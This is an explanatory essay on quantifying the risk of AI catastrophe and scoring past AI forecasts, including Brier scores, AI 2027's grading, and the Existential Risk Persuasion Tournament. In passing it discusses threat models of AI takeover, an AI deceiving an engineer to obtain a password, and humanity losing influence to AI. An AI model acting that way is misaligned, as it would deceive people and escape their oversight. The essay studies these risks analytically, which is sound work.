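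How much the study should lower a risk estimate depends on which outcome the estimate covers. Someone who feared that an AI would kill every human with nuclear weapons should be much less worried. Someone whose estimate covers extinction by any route should lower it less, because an AI that gained control wouldn't need a weapon that can reach everyone. An estimate of the chance that AI takes power should hardly change, since RAND didn't study that outcome. The Observatory noted that the full report treats some ways for AI to start a nuclear war as serious risks, and a war that killed billions would be a catastrophe even if some people survived.

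Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, while the Observatory thinks it would be irresponsible to wait and see. Vermeer instead recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics. His argument against stopping depends on how he weighs benefits against risks, so a better list of routes to catastrophe wouldn't settle it. But his physical precautions would help whichever side is right, because a world with fewer nuclear weapons is safer whether a person, a fault or an AI would have launched them.

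### Covering many routes without counting any twice

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI systems. Because nobody can list every way in which an AI might cause harm, assessors work through a catalogue with four main headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as using the internet), and which parts of society or nature could be harmed.

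For each entry, the assessors imagine the feature at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms would become possible. They trace chains of events forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to the system. Working backwards from a failed power grid, for example, might reveal a route that someone working forwards would overlook.

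This gives broad coverage but less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, because an exact probability for something that has never happened would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

The catalogue's categories overlap on purpose so that fewer dangers are missed, but this means the same danger can appear more than once. For example, an AI that tricks an engineer into revealing a password could appear under both psychology and cybersecurity. Assessors can therefore record which mechanisms different chains share. For closely connected chains, they can draw a Bayesian network, in which a shared cause needs to appear only once. They can also group the results by type of harm, since a single figure for the whole system would hide how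 the risks differ.

One rule in the method could inflate estimates of total risk. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and then select the highest reasonable estimate, so as not to understate a risk. This is sensible for a single danger, but when someone combines the estimates for many routes, a little extra caution about each one can make the total far too high.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, begin with the outcomes rather than the routes. They distinguish human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A future can include more than one of these, so they define the event of interest, $E$, as at least one of them happening. They then divide all futures into those with an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, $C$, and those without one:

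$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

Here $Q$ is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. The last term covers futures such as a slow handover of decisions to AI, in which people permanently lose influence without a disaster. Every future belongs to exactly one of the two branches, so there is no double counting, and the formula is valid however closely the routes are connected.

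Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain a catastrophe. In five of those 100, humanity dies out, which also ends civilisation and human influence. In another three, people survive but civilisation never recovers, and in 12 more, people permanently lose only their influence. Adding the totals for extinction, lost civilisation and lost influence gives 5 + 8 + 17 = 30, which counts the five extinctions three times. The correct total is 5 + 3 + 12 = 20. If nine of the 900 futures without a catastrophe also end in a permanent loss of influence, the total rises to 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%.

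The formula also shows why a single conditional probability can mislead. Suppose a new safeguard prevents 55 of the 100 catastrophes, including five of the 20 that would have ended badly. Of the 45 that remain, 15 end badly. Five fewer futures end badly, even though the chance of avoiding the worst outcomes after a catastrophe has fallen from 80% to 67%.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking an essential step in a route reduces the risk from that route, but that an analyst has to look for alternatives and for weaknesses that several routes share before claiming that the overall risk is lower. They expect the same care from people who warn of disaster. Evidence that an AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause extinction, because populations are scattered and some would adapt.

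Dividing futures into two branches that cover every possibility leaves room for routes nobody has described, but it doesn't establish how much probability to give them. People who saw a shortened list of reasons why a car won't start assigned far too little probability to "all other problems". An analyst who has just studied four detailed routes to catastrophe may likewise underestimate the probability of other routes.

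## Scoring scenarios against what happened

Readers can tell how well a scenario's author judges probabilities only if the scenario includes forecasts whose dates have passed. A list of routes to disaster isn't enough. A few AI scenarios are now old enough to check.

### Turning a link into a question

"Someone builds a large enough quantum computer" is a poor forecasting question, because it has no deadline and people could disagree about what counts as "large enough". A better one is "Will anyone use a quantum computer to factor an RSA-2048 number and publish the factors before 2031?"

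Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues mention a standard for such wording, the *clairvoyance test*, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. A question that is easy to settle often covers a little less than the scenario needs. When they asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, they counted a country only if it officially declared that it had them and there was evidence of at least one test explosion. That leaves out a country that keeps its bomb secret, just as the RSA question would miss a codebreaking machine that a government kept secret.

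Questions about later links in a scenario usually need a condition, such as "If such a machine exists by 2031, will an AI gain access to it?" Forecasters cancel the question when the condition fails. If nobody builds the machine, they never learn how accurate their forecasts about access were.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

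$$(f - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a woman believes there is an 80% chance that her train will be late, and she is right about that chance. If she says 80%, her expected score is 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100% or hedges to 60%, it is 0.20, which is worse.

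The original version of the score is the sum of the squared gaps for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, "late" and "not late" both count, so the score is twice what it would be if only one counted. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses this version, which runs from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing scores from different studies has to check which version each one used.

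Now suppose that the author of the codebreaker scenario forecasts each of its five links at 0.8 and treats them as independent. The first four happen, but the encryption that the AI breaks turns out to protect nothing important. The average score for the links is

$$\frac{4 \times (0.8 - 1)^2 + (0.8 - 0)^2}{5} = \frac{0.16 + 0.64}{5} = 0.16$$

The author's forecast for the whole scenario was $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. The outcome didn't occur, so this forecast scores $0.33^2$, or about 0.11.

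The second score looks better because long scenarios usually fail, so anyone who gives them a low probability will usually score well. A forecaster who knew nothing about the subject and gave every link 0.5 would have given the whole scenario a probability of 0.03 and scored 0.001 on it. That forecaster's average score for the links would be 0.25, much worse than the author's.

The link scores don't measure whether someone combined the links sensibly. A third person might also give each link 0.8 but expect them to hold or fail together, and so give the whole scenario 0.44. That forecast scores 0.19 here, worse than the author's 0.11. If all five links had held, it would have scored 0.31 against the author's 0.45.

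Neither score is strong evidence about the author's calibration. If events that an author calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, exactly four out of five will happen in 41% of such scenarios. If they happen only 60% of the time, the author is badly overconfident, but exactly four out of five will still happen in 26% of such scenarios. Getting four out of five is therefore only slight evidence of good calibration, and weaker still if one common cause decided several of the links. Judging calibration takes dozens of forecasts on unrelated subjects.

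### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Scott Alexander, his later co-author, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that readers who didn't notice the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it was published.

The story "What 2026 Looks Like" doesn't give a probability for each event, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) rates the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 as right, partly right or ambiguous, or wrong.

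| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the 35 claims were right, though the share fell from seven in nine to seven in sixteen as the story got further from 2021. The grades are rough because the grader spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had correctly predicted that text-prediction programs would become chatbots, that chatbots would then write notes to themselves before answering, and that companies would combine them into teams of agents. He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

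He had expected agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. Developers instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. A grader who looks only at the outcome gives him full credit for predicting agents, although he was wrong about how they would be trained. That error matters when later steps in a scenario depend on the training method.

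Kokotajlo was also wrong about chip factories, which took longer to build than he expected. The chip shortage he thought would ease in 2024 got worse. His worst miss was predicting a flood of AI propaganda, with liberals and conservatives using separate versions of the internet by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't sure, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

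### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions, so the pace of real events can be measured against its timeline. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put the overall pace at about 0.65.

That average covers very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, the best score in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and reported the lower figure that resulted.

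By August the estimated pace had risen to roughly 0.7 to 0.9, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of the rise may come from leaving out the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. But a preliminary check in July had already given about 0.75, and revenue has since grown well beyond the scenario's figures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

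Scoring by pace works for a trend but not for a political decision, which a government either makes or doesn't. In the mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese Communist Party brings the country's AI projects together and makes getting computing power for them a high priority. Lifland and colleagues think they would probably have heard by now if this had happened.

| Kind of link | Scenario | Forecast | What happened |
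|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2021 essay | AI assistants arrive in 2026 | Right |
| Technical | *AI 2027* | AI automates much programming in early 2026 | Broadly right |
| Technical | *AI 2027* | Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| Supply | 2021 essay | The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| Political | 2021 essay | The US and China fight over chip controls in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
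| Political | 2021 essay | Political camps use separate internets by 2026 | Wrong |
| Political | *AI 2027* | China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The technical forecasts have been more accurate than the political ones, though two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample. One would expect this difference, since a technical forecaster can extend a trend that thousands of people contribute to, while a political forecaster may have to guess what a few leaders will decide. Real institutions have also fallen short of those in the scenario in ways that could make the danger worse. *AI 2027* predicted that its leading company would be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by now, but Lifland and colleagues don't think Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure.

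None of this tests the steps that people fear most, the rapid growth in AI capabilities and the AI takeover, because they come later in the scenario. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should raise her trust in the rest of *AI 2027*, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thinks the newer scenario may well be harder to get right than the 2021 essay, because it covers many more changes in technology, even though it spans fewer years.

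### The critics and the moving dates

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the calculations behind the dates. The same computational physicist had examined Drexler's machines. Lifland revised the model before the critique came out, and titotal thought that most of the objections still stood.

The best-known objection concerns AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a person. *AI 2027*'s model gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes less time than the one before. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, points out that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years wherever it starts. For example, if the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. This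 is true whether the AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds, so such a model gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

The forecasters have since conceded some of this. Lifland had never fully trusted the 2025 model, which gave December 2028 for an AI able to do any programming task as well as the best engineers. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right. Lifland and colleagues now write that predicting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about the shape of the curve. They give more weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their old method, the new one and a third based on revenue all give similar dates. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously favoured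 numbers that fitted their views.

The forecast dates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows three of the authors' forecasts getting later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again. The forecasts were for when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August, and the AI Futures Project had published no newer update by late November.

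Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but it makes scoring harder. The tournament that Chang and colleagues studied scored the forecast standing on each day and averaged those scores over all the days, so the poor scores from a long period of being wrong still count after a late correction.

In August the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down and the dates pass, nobody can count the miss against them. This usefully separates the technical question from the political one, but a reader who wants to know what will happen also has to forecast what governments will do.

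### What 169 forecasters expected

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about whether humanity would survive the century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's mind much.

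By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
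| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, both close to the worst possible score.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was. Like Kokotajlo in his predictions about chip factories, they expected too much of industries that have to build things.

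Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and again found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by its AI agents. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

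Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A sceptic who always predicts that nothing much will happen can build an excellent record in the same way.

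### Does a good record show who is right about the long run?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that more accurate forecasters were either more or less likely to think AI would destroy humanity. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So neither side in the argument about extinction can cite its short-range record as evidence for its view. The groups differed so little in accuracy that a real connection would have been hard to detect, so the finding doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. The finding also combines all subjects. The experts did better on AI progress, but being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make someone right about whether it will be dangerous.

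More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question passes the clairvoyance test, though relying on one person's word is an odd way to define AGI.

### What makes forecasts better

Combining several people's forecasts is an easy way to improve them. In the tournament, taking the median raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would move an average forecaster ahead of about five in six of the others. Even so, the medians were no more accurate than the rule that extends the current trend.

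Training helps a little too. Chang and colleagues studied four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, in which volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some volunteers were randomly assigned to training in probability, which took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. That would lower a score of 0.16 to about 0.14 or 0.15. The gain is small for one forecast but worthwhile for so little training, and it appeared in every year of the study. People who practised more also did better. The experiment doesn't show which part of the training worked, and most volunteers were well-educated men, so other people might gain more or less from it.

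The training taught people to start from a *base rate*, meaning how often something is true of similar cases. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after its intelligence agencies had expressed high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. Chang and colleagues point out that only about 17% of countries in the Middle East had such weapons at the time, and 13% worldwide. Neither figure could have settled whether Iraq had them, but an analyst who started from 17% would have needed a lot of specific evidence to become nearly certain. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered a base rate.

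Another method helps people choose what to forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks from the questions whose answers would be most informative about a later outcome. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the test outcome was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Because that can't be checked soon, the 21 AI experts looked for earlier events that should change people's estimates of it.

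Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster a 5% chance. One possible early event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 2.5% if it didn't. A second, more dramatic event has only a 1% chance of happening. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 50% if it happened and lower it to about 4.5% if it didn't. Learning whether the first event happened moves the estimate by four percentage points on average, compared with less than one for the second, so the first is the better one to ask about, even though the second sounds more important.

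By the same arithmetic, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each. Someone who would become more worried if a test of AI went badly, but no less worried if it went well, therefore has inconsistent beliefs.

People who disagree about AI also disagree about which events would be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical. The worried group learned most from questions about whether researchers can make AI pursue the intended aims. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. A link that both groups consider informative is the best one to forecast, because the result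 should bring their views closer together. Forecasters made an update of this kind when they lowered their estimates slightly after the novice biology trial.

### Rare and distant events

Most of this evidence covers no more than a few years, but AI scenarios often run for decades. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next five, ten and 25 years, and had to wait until 2022 to score the last of them. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they chose national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which change slowly, rather than something nobody could be expected to predict 25 years ahead, such as who would be the American president.

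Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no advantage in predicting border changes. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where expertise hadn't helped even in the short run. This suggests that experts should be tested on near-term questions before their distant forecasts on the same subject are trusted. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

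They also describe a common mistake in judging risk over long periods, which is to add or average the yearly risks. If the years are independent, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to about 63% over a century, but adding gives 100% and averaging gives 1%.

Tetlock and colleagues cite Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and the political scientist Mark Blyth among those who think long-range forecasting is impossible because a small early difference can change the course of history. The result for nuclear weapons is evidence against this as a general rule, but only weak evidence that something as new as advanced AI can be forecast.

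Taleb's other complaint, that scores for yes-or-no forecasts don't account for how much an event matters, is harder to answer. Suppose a man thinks his cellar has no chance of flooding, while his neighbour gives hers a 1% chance each year and buys insurance. If 1% is right for both houses, his cellar has an 82% chance of staying dry for 20 years. For each year without a flood, his Brier score is a perfect 0 and hers is 0.0001. For a year in which both cellars flood, his is 1 and hers is 0.98. The score barely distinguishes between the two forecasts, although only the neighbour's led to buying insurance.

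Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their results depended on events that nearly happened. Counting Iran as having built a nuclear bomb before 2022 increased the experts' advantage, while assuming a nuclear war had happened eliminated it. Every record of AI forecasting so far comes from years without an AI catastrophe, and a single catastrophe could change the rankings just as much.
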